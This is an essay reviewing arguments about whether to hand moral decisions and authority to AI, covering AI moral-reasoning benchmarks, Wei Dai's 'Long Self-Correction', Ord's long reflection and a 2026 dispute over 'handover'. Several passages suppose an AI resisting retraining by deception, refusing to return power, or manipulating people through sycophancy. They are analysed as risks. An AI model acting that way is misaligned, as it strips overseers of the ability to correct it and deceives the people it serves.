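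The main argument is that AI could be better than people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, and whatever compassion they have is a by-product, whereas developers can aim for compassion directly. Bentham's Bulldog suspects he would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. His evidence is that when asked about high-stakes decisions, models give more reasonable answers than most people. That isn't very strong evidence, since politicians also give reasonable answers before they take office.

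One objection to the natural compromise, in which AI advises and humans decide, is that it would be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If the AI is the better judge, it will usually be right when the two disagree, so the veto will mostly make things worse. People also accept the advice they mind least, so after a few decades the remaining moral errors would be the ones they were most determined to keep.

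The chess comparison assumes that both players want to win the same game. A veto can be useful against an adviser who plays better but may have a different goal. People will be in this situation until they are confident that the first condition on his list is met. Once they are, his argument is much stronger.

Another way to avoid handing over moral judgement is to build AI that enforces roughly today's values. Bentham's Bulldog asks readers to imagine that the ancient Egyptians had done this. If nobody fixes values, they will drift over long periods towards whatever spreads most easily, and may end up both alien and wrong. So he doesn't consider the strangeness of an AI's conclusions a special drawback of his proposal, since the far future will be strange in any case. He would rather have it follow from good reasoning than from selection for values that spread.

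He also roughly compares the value of three possible futures. In an "optimal world", the future follows the right values. In a "compromise world", it follows a bargain among reasonable moral views. For example, if half of humanity would become total utilitarians on reflection, an AI might act as if it were a parliament in which total utilitarians held half the seats. In an "unguided world", nobody guides the future by any particular moral view, much as now. He guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the optimal world, and that the unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. He expects reflective AI to produce the optimal world if there are moral truths and the compromise world if there are none, and humans to produce the unguided world.

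Suppose both fractions are exactly a tenth, and a hand-off either works or leaves a future worth nothing. If there are moral truths, a hand-off then beats permanent human control as long as it has more than a 1% chance of working. If there are none, it needs a chance of more than 10%. Taken at face value, these thresholds would justify handing the universe to systems that are probably misaligned, a far lower standard than the strong evidence he asks for.

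The two can be reconciled, because people can wait and hand over later, when the odds are better. But he argues that events may move too fast for human decision-makers, which makes waiting look risky. The calculation also assigns failure a value of zero, although a misaligned AI could create a future much worse than an empty one. The proposal's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the conditions, and anyone who found the estimates convincing would be tempted to skip those conditions.

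### Reflection as a wider target

Developers would also have to build such a system. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill distinguishes three aims they might have. A value-aligned AI aims to do good, a corrigible AI accepts correction from at least some humans, and a controlled AI cannot do serious harm even if it tries. MacAskill wants work on all three, but thinks value-alignment matters more when we care about how good the future will be. A president with principled advisers will probably make better decisions than one advised by cronies. And if AI takes power anyway, one that cares somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing Earth and do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

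MacAskill also suggests that there is probably much more room for error in specifying how an AI should reflect than in specifying its values. Suppose engineers train an AI to care only about human welfare. If leaving out animals is a mistake, the AI has no reason to look for it and some reason to resist attempts to change its values. Now suppose they train another AI to work out whose welfare matters, but make it trust common intuitions a little too much. This AI might start out just as wrong about animals, but it could still reason its way to a better view and correct the engineers' mistake.

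This is a good argument, although nobody knows how large an error such a system could correct. The advantage applies only to errors that further reflection exposes. An AI that gave too much weight to simple theories might instead become steadily more confident in a simple and terrible one.

Cotton-Barratt's *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* considers the similar idea of aligning AI with "the good" rather than with humans. The hope is that agents who start close enough to good reflective governance will end up with roughly the same morality. Developers would teach a system to reflect on moral questions and make this one of its core values. They would also need to give it a starting point. One option is to show it many things that humans value, much as parents do with children, though this could leave out something important. Another is to point it towards the values of socially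 evolved intelligent life in general, although intelligent aliens might have settled on a different morality.

Cotton-Barratt has the intuition that moral reflection is simpler than human values, and so might be easier to instil in an AI. But training a system to reflect well in easy cases gives little assurance that it will still do so once it is superintelligent. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests a more modest use, as a "backup saving throw", a phrase from role-playing games for a last chance to escape disaster. Developers would aim to keep AI under human direction but also begin its moral education, so that if it somehow ended up in control, it might work out the right thing to do. Cotton-Barratt had considered this for a couple of years without deciding whether it was a good idea.

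The main worry is that a moral education might make AI harder to correct. Suppose a system concludes that the workers who exist for four minutes are being wronged, and its engineers decide to retrain it so that it stops objecting. A corrigible system would let them, but one that wants above all to do what is right would have a reason to stop them, by deception if necessary, even if its conclusion were mistaken. The fallback would then help cause the loss of control it was supposed to soften. Cotton-Barratt finds this the most concerning obstacle, but notes that some disobedience is welcome, such as refusing to help a user commit murder.

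MacAskill wrote in 2025 that companies probably would not produce AI that is morally uncertain and wants to do whatever is actually best. They had probably not thought about it, and they had little interest in improving futures in which humans lose power. They also want products that make predictable judgements, stay close to the status quo and avoid controversy. The risk of losing control of such AI is another, more respectable reason not to build it.

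Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has gone further in this direction than that prediction suggests. Bentham's Bulldog approvingly quotes the document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, which expresses the hope that Claude will be good by the standards of a "true, universal ethics" if one exists. If none does, the standard is any consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into, and failing that, the document's own ideals as reflection would refine them. Anthropic also trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This resembles the arrangement Cotton-Barratt thought possible in principle, in which an AI develops its own moral view but does not act on it against the people in charge.

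Commercial training could still limit this reflection. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse and Adelstein discussed whether selecting against moral conclusions that people find weird could lock in something mediocre. If a company trains out every answer that shocks its customers, its model will end up with the customers' opinions however long it reflects.

### How good AI is at moral philosophy

AI has made rapid progress in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a formal proof and developers can train models by rewarding correct proofs. Moral philosophy allows no such check, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence of ability in moral philosophy than one might expect.

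Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written about AI, a subject that at least allows experiments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, tested public models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. One task, scoring philosophical arguments, was closer to ethics, and the models did worse at it than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful.

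Tests of moral reasoning have given mixed results. Many evaluations measure what a model values. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, point out that far fewer test whether a model can reason from a moral principle to a verdict. Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, tried to measure the reasoning directly. Experts wrote marking schemes for 1,000 moral dilemmas, with about 23,000 criteria in total. Each one names something a good answer should do, such as identifying a relevant consideration or explaining how two considerations interact. An automated judge decides whether a model's answer meets each criterion. Even the best models fell well short of full marks.

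Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this test was unfair. The philosophers had listed everything that might matter in a case, while the models had written ordinary answers, which aren't expected to be exhaustive. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking schemes too. On 100 cases, three leading models' schemes covered 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' schemes, whereas their ordinary answers had scored around 70%. The models also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had missed. And 44% of the philosophers' schemes broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting those schemes raised the models' original scores by an average of 18 points.

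This is good evidence that the first result was too pessimistic, but it is only weak support for handing moral decisions to AI. Zhu and Lazar ran the same test on four small, older models, and one of them, LLaMA 3.1 8B, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Few people would trust LLaMA 3.1 8B with major moral decisions. If it can list the considerations in a dilemma about as well as the best models can, then listing them is the easy part, and the test is little evidence of who can weigh them. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish knowing what matters from organising it into a sound answer. They cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases, which is some evidence against models meeting the condition about coherence.

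In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) set out to measure something closer to the weighing of arguments. Their main dataset contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument for qualities such as strength, correctness and centrality to the position. Models rate the same arguments, and the score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A perfect judge would get only about 85, because the experts do not fully agree with one another.

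The full index also tests decision theory and whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever rates two claims as more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start reaching the ceiling on judging arguments within about a year.

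Models are improving at philosophy, even on questions whose answers nobody can look up. But the index measures agreement with particular human experts, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments. A model with better judgment than Cooper's would lose marks wherever the two disagreed. The index can show that AI is approaching the level of a good human judge, but handing over moral decisions requires AI to exceed that level, and showing that would take a different kind of test.

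### Answers that nobody can check

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He places current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. He is optimistic mainly because humans already know things that nobody can verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with the appearance of age. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason that turned out to work for philosophy, though it did not design them for that. Developers who aim at philosophical skill directly might do better.

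In one of his plans, human philosophers would grade AI systems and select some that are slightly better at philosophy than they are. This could work because people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write. The selected systems would then grade the next generation and choose slightly better ones, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they liked the conclusion.

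On the podcast, Moorhouse was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. Errors could add up, because a long run of sound judgements is much less likely than a single one. Humans at the bottom of the ladder also could not tell a brilliant argument at the top from a clever bad one. Bentham's Bulldog himself suggests that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the ladder would select for skill in reasoning without settling which of them is right.

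His preferred plan comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another looked for simple theories. They would test these systems on questions whose answers people can check, such as forecasts and math problems, and then put the moral questions to whichever did best. If systems with very different methods agreed, that would be further evidence that they were right.

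This would at least filter out bad habits of thought. But a system could forecast elections perfectly and still start from the wrong intuition about whether a contented digital servant has a good life, and its forecasting record would not reveal the mistake. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may depend on starting intuitions. Agreement between the systems would be less impressive if they had all learned their intuitions from the same human writing.

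A more immediate line of work uses expert ratings of arguments as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines whether ratings like Cooper's can improve models' conceptual reasoning as well as measure it. This might produce many competent judges cheaply. The difficulty of going beyond the experts would remain, but competent judges would still be useful to people who make the decisions themselves.

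### Whether moral judgement needs experience

A reader of the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked Moorhouse whether relying on AI for moral reflection would be a problem if moral sense theory were true and AI lacked that sense. He saw no strong reason why AI could not, in principle, reason about morality as humans do. He was more worried about AI that only appears to reason and actually tells people what they want to hear. Skills are much easier to train when there are plenty of uncontroversial right answers to learn from, but people often disagree even about what good moral reasoning looks like.

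A narrower form of the objection does not depend on moral sense theory. A system that has never felt anything may not understand why pain is bad, just as someone blind from birth may miss something about colour. Bentham's Bulldog answers that models pick up human intuitions from human writing and already agree that pointless agony is bad. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if moral insight does require consciousness, people should build conscious AI to do the philosophy.

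The moral intuitions that AI takes from human writing are most reliable where humans have plenty of experience to write about. Nobody has written from experience about being copied a thousand times or living for four minutes, yet AI would have to settle moral questions about such cases. The proposal to build conscious philosophers is also partly circular. To treat them well, people would need to know which systems are conscious and what they are owed, and these are among the questions the philosophers are meant to answer.

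### Self-government

Even a wise, well-tested AI would make decisions that people now make for themselves, and many would object to a benevolent dictator for that reason alone. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already hand decisions to representatives and do not let children vote, and that democracy may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. His main reply is that he expects nearly all future beings to be digital, so keeping power with humans would disenfranchise almost everyone. If AI is more likely than humans to take digital minds seriously, he estimates that handing decisions to AI would benefit at least billions of beings for each human who lost a say.

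It is unclear, though, who could dismiss a superintelligence the way voters can dismiss a representative. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early hand-off to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. But an AI that ran the courts and was far more capable than any human could refuse to honour that process. He argues that leaving power with humans can also be irreversible, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. That is true, but humans who keep power can still hand it over later. If they hand it over now and the AI changes its mind about returning it, they may never get it back.

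The argument from digital voters also assumes that they would vote freely. A company that could create ten million digital citizens could design them all to agree with it. To prevent this kind of power grab, Bentham's Bulldog suggests building the most powerful systems in an international project, or requiring the leading models from rival companies to agree on a plan before it takes effect.

Some people would reject the hand-off even if all of this worked. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty no matter how much they reflected or how little they did wrong. On the opposing view, a great future must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps even in who lives in it. He thinks the two sides might be able to trade, and the offer to leave humans the solar system is one possible deal.

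Whether to hand authority to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called the expectation of a hand-off "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thinks it would be good.

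Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

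Amodei replied the same day. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’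 free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction matters here because supporters of handing moral decisions to AI often start from self-driving cars. They say it is irrational to insist on driving once software is statistically safer than people. A regulator can count crashes, and everyone agrees that fewer is better. But nobody could use statistics in the same way to establish that an AI had chosen the right number of digital minds to create, so the argument for self-driving cars does not extend to that decision.

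Democratic legitimacy is a less clear test of whether a hand-off to AI is acceptable. A parliament could give digital minds the vote through proper procedures, and within a few years AI would be governing by majority. Bentham's Bulldog considers this one of the more promising routes to a hand-off and fully consistent with the liberal tradition. Anyone who wanted to rule it out on grounds of self-determination would first have to explain why digital minds have no claim to it.

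## The case that people must correct their own flaws before building superintelligence

Before handing decisions to AI on Bentham's Bulldog's terms, people would have to check the systems for hidden aims and recognise philosophy better than their own. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) doubts that they can. Dai, whom Moorhouse interviewed for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, is a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, and has written about AI safety for many years. He thinks humans are too flawed to build powerful AI, to oversee it, or to serve as the model for its values, and that these flaws would make even an AI that did exactly what people wanted dangerous.

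Dai proposes a "Long Self-Correction", a long process in which people try to fix themselves, as an alternative to the more familiar ideas of an AI pause and the long reflection. The process might fail, and Dai thinks people should not build superintelligence until it has largely succeeded. An AI pause leaves open how long to wait and what for. The long reflection has a purpose, but Dai rejects what its name suggests, that people mainly lack time to think and that more time, or AI that thinks for them, would be enough. A judge who takes bribes won't become fair just because the court allows more time for each case.

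### Eight flaws

Dai lists eight flaws, and chose them because they look hard to fix even with help from AI or with enhanced human intelligence:

1. People have no workable moral framework. Judging actions by their results, by rules, or by the character they express all leads to serious problems.
2. They are bad at philosophy and at long-range strategy.
3. They don't realise how bad they are at these things.
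4. Morality is in practice partly a contest for status, and in most places careful philosophy and strategy lose points.
5. People care a great deal about things that only some can have, such as power and rank, yet those who plan for the long-term future hardly ever discuss this.
6. They are easy to lead astray, whether through flattery, infatuation, hero worship, spirituality or a plausible argument.
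7. Nobody understands the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to fix many of these problems.
8. People underestimate how flawed they are and how the problems interlock, so they put too much faith in partial solutions.

These flaws would reinforce one another in the society that runs digital workers for four minutes and then deletes them. An owner who questioned the practice would lose standing among other owners. A flattering AI adviser could give the owner reasons to continue, and the owner would have no accepted method for judging them.

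Dai's evidence for overconfidence comes from people who were trying hard to do good. One example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, planned to give away a fortune but was convicted of fraud. Another is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in its early years hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. One commenter replied that FTX looked like a case of fraud and bad incentives that had little to do with philosophy. Another said that Bankman-Fried only had to follow ordinary rules. Both have a point, and a few conspicuous failures can't show how often ambitious altruists misjudge themselves.

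People who defend a moral view in public gain or lose status with their audience, and the view that wins the most approval may not be the best supported. Few people like to admit that they argue partly for status, so Dai suspects that the subject will stay neglected however much philosophy progresses. He wonders why no branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, studies how to use status motives. He also grants that discussing status openly could make people less altruistic.

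A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* offered Rutger Bregman's School for Moral Ambition as an example. It runs competitive fellowships for students at elite universities who would otherwise go into consulting or finance, and presents doing good as the prestigious choice. Dai replied that he mostly meant analysing how status-seeking and altruism diverge, which is different from using status-seeking to encourage altruism.

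*Wei Dai's Shortform* gives a more encouraging example from LessWrong, the forum where Dai has spent much of his adult life. People there gain status by pointing out where others have not been careful or sceptical enough, so competing for status can reward careful thought if the group values it. The desire for status may therefore be an easier flaw to fix than the list suggests, since changing what a group admires is a smaller task than removing the desire for admiration.

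### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai had set out the underlying reasoning in 2019, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. A good long-term future seems to depend on getting many philosophical questions right, and people find these questions hard. Dai knew of five ways in which AI might still turn out well:

- People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
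- People solve "metaphilosophy", which means coming to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI.
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated humans.
- Humanity stops technological progress after developing AI but before settling space, and reflects for a very long time.
- AI systems stay corrigible to their users, and enough users care about philosophy. The AI protects these users and their share of the universe until they find the answers.

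Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on each of these paths. Competitors may rush, governments may fail to coordinate, and powerful technology may corrupt people's values before they have examined them. The path through corrigible AI also works only if philosophical ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the paths he and others could think of, and that failing to find an easy solution after a long search is evidence that the problem is hard. That is fair, but the evidence is weaker if, as another commenter observed, almost nobody has been searching. Dai also granted a significant chance that people can solve philosophical problems well enough for a "pretty good" future without much difficulty. This does not resolve the worry about a merely good future, which a society might get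 by answering only the easier questions.

In the longest exchange in the comments, someone preparing an entry for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, was most optimistic about corrigible AI. The commenter thought people could build it first and then work on metaphilosophy with its help. If some questions might corrupt the person answering them, the AI could hold those back until it and its overseers had a theory of how values become corrupted.

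Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a branch of philosophy, and that if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, AI probably won't help much either, and will meanwhile be speeding up technology. The commenter saw no reason to expect this, arguing that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them there than in engineering. Neither had much evidence in 2019. The steady rise in scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index gives the commenter some support, but Dai worried that philosophy would fall behind technology, which could happen even while AI got better at both.

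### Why AI may not fix the flaws

Dai expects such a gap mainly because training AI takes huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy and long-range strategy offer little of either. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares this to early image generators, which could produce a convincing face but often drew hands with six fingers. Image generators have since become much better at hands, but anyone can spot an extra finger, while even an expert can miss the flaw in a bad argument about population ethics.

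AI could even slow philosophy down. In forum comments, Dai warns that AI may become better at producing plausible ideas, and at persuading people that their own bad ideas are good, than at making real progress. People who are easily misled would then encounter a constant supply of persuasive errors. Dai sees early signs of this in sycophantic chatbots and in reports of "AI psychosis", in which people become caught up in delusions while talking to a chatbot.

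Giving people better arguments does not avoid the problem, because every philosophical argument leads to replies, which lead to more replies. If each one had only three replies, the tenth round alone would contain 59,049 arguments. AI could write them all, but no person could read them carefully, and philosophers who have read the same literature already disagree about what follows from it. Someone has to judge which lines of argument matter. Dai expects that many people will be tempted to leave that judgment to AI too, especially if new technology keeps raising urgent questions.

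The same doubts apply to viatopia, in which better arguments are supposed to win out over time. Dai objects that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thinks a solution would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepted it. But if he is right that the vast majority can't reflect well, past moral progress must have happened without most people doing so, and a society may not need everyone to agree on a method before it can improve.

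Bentham's Bulldog shares much of this low opinion of human judgement but takes it as a reason to let AI decide, since he thinks AI will probably come closer than humans to the right moral answers, even if it doesn't reach them. In a similar argument, someone on the EA Forum told Dai that Claude already reasons better about philosophy than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public, and starts from better values. Dai replied that different people may get very different answers from AI, and asked what Musk was hearing from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's own company. The question matters because powerful people can choose which AIs advise them, and some can also influence how those AIs are built.

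Dai is not certain that AI will lag in philosophy. He has noted that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because philosophers and strategists mostly don't have to wait for experiments, as scientists often do. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about philosophy. Faster work would still help only if the reasoning were sound.

Asked how he would spend $1 billion on AI labour if no pause happened, Dai put strategy ahead of philosophy, because he thinks people are so bad at high-level strategy that good advice on it might do more good. He would first ask a competent AI what questions he should be asking it. So even Dai would rely on AI advice if he had to, though he would still need a way to know that the advice was good and to persuade the public and its leaders to trust it.

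### Ord's reply

Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) describes the long reflection, strongly agreed with Dai in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He would endorse both the long reflection and the long self-correction rather than choose between them, and he read Dai's list as an account of how people would have to change during a long reflection. He would add scientific work on what a civilisation can achieve and what trade-offs it would face, especially before any irreversible step.

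Dai and Ord also both draw hope from humanity's past progress. Dai finds it mysterious that humans have made any progress on these flaws, but thinks it may continue to build on itself if nobody gains the power to derail it. Ord sees about three thousand years of dramatic improvement through philosophy, politics, civil society, religion and more, often with only a tiny number of people, out of contact with one another, free to think about such things. He expects this process to succeed if humanity removes the traps where it could get stuck and allows enough time, ideally thousands of years. Nobody designed the process, and Ord is wary of giving it a formal structure now because that could make getting stuck more likely.

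Ord was not fully convinced, however. He said he had not explicitly thought about many of the flaws when he wrote the book, and he was unsure how to make precise the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. It could mean that their conclusions are unreliable. If philosophers split evenly among three incompatible views, at least two-thirds of them are wrong. But philosophers can be wrong about most open questions in every century and still settle a few of them, and Ord's optimism requires only this kind of slow progress.

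### Which comes first, safety or correction

They differ most clearly on what should come first. Ord's strategy in *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security?* quotes, puts the long reflection after existential security, a state in which the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage in which Ord writes that security will give people "room to breathe".

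Dai thinks humanity will reach existential security only once people have largely corrected their flaws. Even if humanity had protected itself against every other danger, people with these flaws could still drift into values they would never leave, or grow overconfident and end the correction too soon. Either mistake could permanently destroy humanity's potential, so it would also count as an existential catastrophe.

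Ord replied that it is still roughly right for people to deal with current dangers and build good defences against future ones before they settle down to reflect. He expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them along the way, and he acknowledges that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as security. People could become safe from war or engineered pandemics before they are much wiser, but they would have to become wiser to be safe from their own bad judgement. The disagreement is also about how quickly the danger falls. If each year carries a 0.1% chance of going permanently wrong, a process that lasts 3,000 years has only a 5% chance of finishing. If the yearly risk halves every century because people are correcting their flaws, the chance is about 82% no matter how long the process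 lasts. But if the yearly risk starts at 1%, the same halving gives a chance of only about 13%.

These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that Dai and Ord each address half the problem. Ord's fire defences lower the starting risk, and Dai's correction makes that risk keep falling. The weaker part of Ord's reply is his expectation that traps will be slow. It fits the past, when ideas spread through people and books, but may not hold once AI can argue with everyone at once.

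### Before or after superintelligence

People also disagree about whether the long reflection would happen before or after superintelligence. *The Precipice* was not fully explicit, so Dai asked Ord in the thread. Ord answered that he had envisaged it coming before, and thought MacAskill had too. Dai's self-correction also comes before. But MacAskill's essay, published by Forethought in January 2026, presents viatopia as part of a vision for what follows superintelligence. Since he counts the long reflection as one form of viatopia, a reader could easily conclude that it comes afterwards.

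| Idea | When it happens | Who does most of the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Long reflection, as Ord meant it | Before superintelligence | People, with narrower AI tools |
| Long Self-Correction | Before superintelligence | People, who also have to change |
| Viatopia | After superintelligence | People, with superintelligent help |

This greatly affects the claim that AI is the main way to improve moral reflection. MacAskill counts on superintelligence to speed up that reflection, but people cannot rely on this if the reflection has to come first. Ord does not think humanity has to accept the risk of building superintelligence. In an ideally managed world, he would have people develop many narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematical software Mathematica. They would delay the most dangerous technologies until they were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable,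 or had worked out a safer version.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview with him, makes a related argument for gradual progress, which lets people stay involved and respond when something goes wrong. An irreversible process would require them to specify human values perfectly before starting it.

Some deliberative AI, such as a fact-checker or a forecasting tool, would fit Ord's preference well. A reflection coach fits less well, because it needs a broad understanding of language and of the person using it. So the tools that are easiest to trust, such as theorem provers, may help least with the flaws on Dai's list.

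Supporters of a pause also disagree about when AI should stop advancing. One participant in an EA Forum discussion thought a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help significantly with the problems people wanted to solve. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early pause would build the institutions and the precedent for a later one, and that researchers could use the time to make the next systems better at philosophy. He conceded that the best time is unclear if people have the will for only one short pause. This matters because nobody has yet shown that there is enough political will for even one.

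In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, agrees that a good future probably depends on answering hard philosophical questions. But he denies that people must answer them, or even know how they would do so, before they build advanced AI. He argues that people make philosophical mistakes all the time and still get by, and that what matters now is taking the next few steps well. Developers could first build AI that follows instructions and does not go rogue, and then use it to prepare for harder questions.

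Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation, which he considers more urgent. Researchers would be working with AI that could manipulate them, and deciding what counts as manipulation in unfamiliar cases takes philosophical judgement. They can't safely leave that question for the AI to settle later. This is close to Dai's worry about people who are easy to lead astray, so even on Carlsmith's more relaxed view, people would have to deal with part of the problem early.

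### Whether the flaws are really flaws

Several commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thought that Dai had misjudged what needs correcting. One compared status-seeking to Chesterton's fence, G. K. Chesterton's image of a barrier that nobody should remove before learning why it is there. Most societies may give philosophers little status because practical work usually does more good than theorising. Status and power also motivate many people to do anything at all. And people defer to institutions partly regardless of how good their work is, and this deference may help hold a society together. If reformers removed it, the institutions could collapse before anything better replaced them.

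This is a reason to be careful, but a motive that is useful for running a town council may still be dangerous in someone deciding who owns the stars. The same commenter questioned whether there is any moral framework to find. On this view, moral rules began as rules that helped tribes survive, and the great ethical theories are rough summaries of them. People would then need to answer only the specific questions that matter before an irreversible step, a much shorter list. Some of those questions would still be very hard, such as whether it is wrong to create a happy servant and then delete it.

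Another reader asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, and suspected that the answer was never. If, as Dai claims, people overrate their competence and don't understand what good philosophy is, they may declare the correction complete when it has hardly begun, or keep finding reasons to wait. Dai hopes they will eventually be able to justify reshaping the universe, but he does not describe a test for this.

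Humanity may have an easier goal than making people better. One commenter proposed that it concentrate on preventing mistakes it cannot undo, such as an AI takeover, and handle the rest by trial and error. Another suggested starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, and not pushing any set of values to its limit. Both proposals would reduce the damage that flawed people can do. But someone still has to judge which steps are irreversible, and treating a race to settle space as just another experiment could be a very serious mistake.

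All of these plans, including Dai's, depend on large-scale coordination. Dai mentions that people are bad at this but leaves it off his main list, while the commenter who defended status-seeking called it the real bottleneck. It does seem to be the problem to solve first, because to delay superintelligence long enough to correct themselves, people in rival countries and companies would have to cooperate while they were still overconfident, competitive and easy to lead astray.

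The remaining objection concerns the historical progress that Dai and Ord both rely on. One commenter attributes it to ordinary causes, such as machines that made it cheaper to do without slaves and cameras that gave public figures more reason to appear kind. People still say they oppose cruelty to animals and then pay for it, and the commenter takes this as a sign that their underlying values have hardly changed. If so, past improvement depended on particular technologies and incentives, and it could stop or reverse when those change, however long humanity waits.

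## The case that moral progress comes from practice and competition, not planned reflection

If past moral progress depended on particular technologies and incentives, waiting and thinking may not produce more of it. Some critics of planned reflection go further and argue that moral views improve when people have to live by them, compete with neighbours who live differently, and bear the consequences of their mistakes. On this view, a society that paused to reflect would give up its main way of learning.

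### A world that may not change

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that the main drawback of a long reflection is the kind of government it would require, rather than the delay. If civilisation could last a billion years, ten thousand years of thought would take up one part in 100,000 of that time, and a better answer about how to use the stars could easily be worth the wait.

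Large changes usually come from millions of small choices about where to live, what to buy and how many children to have, which tend to push in the same direction. There is seldom a single decision that somebody could veto. Cities came to depend on cars without anyone deciding that they should. Within a few decades, such changes can become so extensive that undoing them would be enormously expensive, even if it is possible in principle. Hanson argues that preventing them for centuries would require an authority to control ordinary life everywhere. That would be far more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and would amount to world government.

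After several generations under the freeze, many people would also come to see a static world as proper, or even ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever, which would cause the lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent.

Ord could reply that Hanson is attacking a ban nobody proposed. In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that life and progress in most areas would carry on during the reflection. He offered the Renaissance as a model, since it ran for centuries across many fields while the rest of life continued. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the idea as an exact proposal, and defends a version that might take only a few years because AI would do much of the thinking.

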